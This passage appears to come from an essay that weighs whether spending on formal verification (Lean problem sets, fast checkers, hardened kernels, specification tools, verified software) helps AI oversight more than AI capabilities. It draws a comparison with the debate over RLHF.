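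One critic thought the effect was far larger. The critic believed that RLHF was the main difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT's success did as much for capabilities as an extra $10 billion of investment. The researcher replied that training on examples of good conversations would have worked nearly as well, and that ChatGPT impressed the public so much because they had not noticed how good language models already were.

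The critic also accused defenders of RLHF of using two different comparisons. Some had said their research was valuable because it might not have happened without them, so they couldn't also excuse its effect on capabilities by saying somebody else would have done it anyway. This is why O and C need the same comparison. The defenders' two claims are compatible only if doing the work early helped safety more than it helped capabilities, for example by giving researchers extra years to study the method's failures.

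The argument that others would have done the work anyway is at least as strong for Lean as for RLHF, given who pays for Lean. But that argument reduces the credit for helping oversight as well as the blame for speeding up AI. Checker rewards look safer than RLHF in another respect, because they directly improve only formal proofs and verified programs, while RLHF can improve a model's response to almost any request.

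Verification work may not keep helping oversight more than it helps capabilities. A proof checker's kernel, unlike a human rater, can check a proof that no person understands. This makes it more useful to overseers than RLHF, but it also lets developers use checker rewards to train models well beyond human ability.

The researcher argues that RLHF research is not automatically good for safety and needs a specific argument that it addresses an important failure. The same applies to work on proof checkers, and the argument is much stronger for some investments than for others.

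### Five kinds of investment

The next table compares five ways to spend money on verification. Its ratings are rough judgements, since nobody has measured the effects of this spending against what would have happened without it.

| Investment | Gain for AI developers | Gain for overseers | What openness changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem sets | Large, because provers need new statements to train on | Moderate, because tests show what a model can verify | Anyone can train on the problems, which then become less useful as tests |
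| Fast checking servers | Large, because training involves millions of attempts | Small, because an overseer can usually wait | Smaller developers gain most, since large ones can build their own |
| Hardened kernels | Moderate, because fewer false proofs earn a reward | Large, because one false proof can be disastrous | Outsiders can look for bugs and repeat the checks |
| Specification tools | Small if they help people review, larger if they write specifications automatically | Large, because a kernel can't tell whether a specification is adequate | More people can examine a specification, but developers can turn it into a training problem |
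| Verified software | Small to moderate, because it provides training data and makes agents easier to sell | Large, because it limits what agents and attackers can do | Users can check the proofs, and developers can train on them |

Problem sets are the hardest to judge, because the same set can be used both to test models and to train them. Ehrenborg's *Benchmarks for AI-assisted Formal Verification* describes a set from the Beneficial AI Foundation that measures how well models verify software, with 7,141 tasks in Lean and 5,363 in Verus and Dafny. AlphaProof trained on about 80 million statements, so a large company gains little from the number of tasks alone, although good problems about software are scarcer than problems about mathematics. Keeping some of the tasks private would preserve the set's value as a test and make it less useful to developers for training.

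The effect on oversight also depends on which skill the problems exercise. The newsletter *May-June 2025 Progress in Guaranteed Safe AI* describes CLEVER, a benchmark in which a model has to write a specification that matches a hidden one, then write a program and prove that it meets the specification. The models tested in 2025 struggled with this. Practising on such problems might make a model better at writing specifications, the part of verification where overseers most need help, whereas another collection of Olympiad problems would mainly produce better provers.

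Faster checking helps overseers the least. *July-October 2025 Progress in Guaranteed Safe AI* covers one example, Eleanstic, which checks many proofs in parallel across different versions of Mathlib. As a made-up example, suppose a new server cuts the time to check a proof from 10 seconds to 1. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 wrote 8,192 proofs in each round of training, so its developers would save about 20 hours of processor time per round. An overseer who checks ten proofs a day would save 90 seconds. Speed would matter more to overseers if they had to check every action of a large group of agents in real time.

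Obvious faults in a proof checker's kernel can ruin a training run, so developers benefit greatly from the first repairs. After that, one false proof per million attempts might do little harm to training, especially if stricter checks keep the model from learning to repeat it. An overseer relying on a single proof about a bank's software has much more reason to pay for a verified checker. Safety funding therefore probably does more good when spent on the last and most difficult improvements than on the first ones.

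Some evidence suggests that Lean already catches errors in practice. About 45 per cent of OpenAI's 722 mathematics papers came with Lean code. By mid-November, according to Xena, OpenAI had retracted three papers because of a sign error, and none of the three came with Lean code. This is only suggestive, because even if the retractions had nothing to do with Lean, all three papers would lack Lean code about one time in six.

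Specification tools look most likely to help oversight more than capabilities, provided they help people understand and criticize specifications. ARIA's plan includes such tools, and in its *Safeguarded AI programme thesis* ARIA asks how people and AI can write and review formal documents together, and how to keep the resulting capabilities beneficial and governable. A tool that writes specifications without human help is riskier, because it could turn ordinary programming tasks into an almost unlimited supply of training problems. Even a tool for finding bad specifications can help developers clean their training data, as the CriticLean judge did for mathematical translations.

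Verified software has a clearer benefit, because verified encryption and permission systems are defensive technologies in Sandbrink and colleagues' sense. But Amazon also hopes that mathematical guarantees will make customers willing to let agents move money and approve claims. A guarantee that covers only part of what can go wrong could encourage companies to give agents more power than the evidence justifies. Cook told Computer Weekly that formal verification can prove that an agent's policy has no gaps, but this is true only of the gaps that the specification rules out.

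Openness is especially valuable for oversight. Cook and Bice argue that customers, auditors and regulators can trust a proof more easily when they can inspect the tools behind it. *Open tools and standards for scaling software verification* (Tegmark, 2026) presents public "trust pages" for verified projects, including the Lean version of zlib. A secret proof would give an outside overseer no more assurance than the company's word. Publishing proofs also gives developers more training data, but they can already use Mathlib and the published proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

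Funders could replace some of these judgements with measurements. Before releasing a problem set, a group could train a small open model on it and test the model's informal reasoning before and after training, as Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend for safety research in general. For a specification tool, the group could plant errors in specifications and see whether reviewers find more of them with the tool. Manifund's funding proposal *Formalizing mathematical AI safety research in Lean* suggests a related experiment on how well people spot maliciously written formal statements, with and without help from AI. Such experiments would show what a project can do, but the group would still have to guess what other people were about to release.
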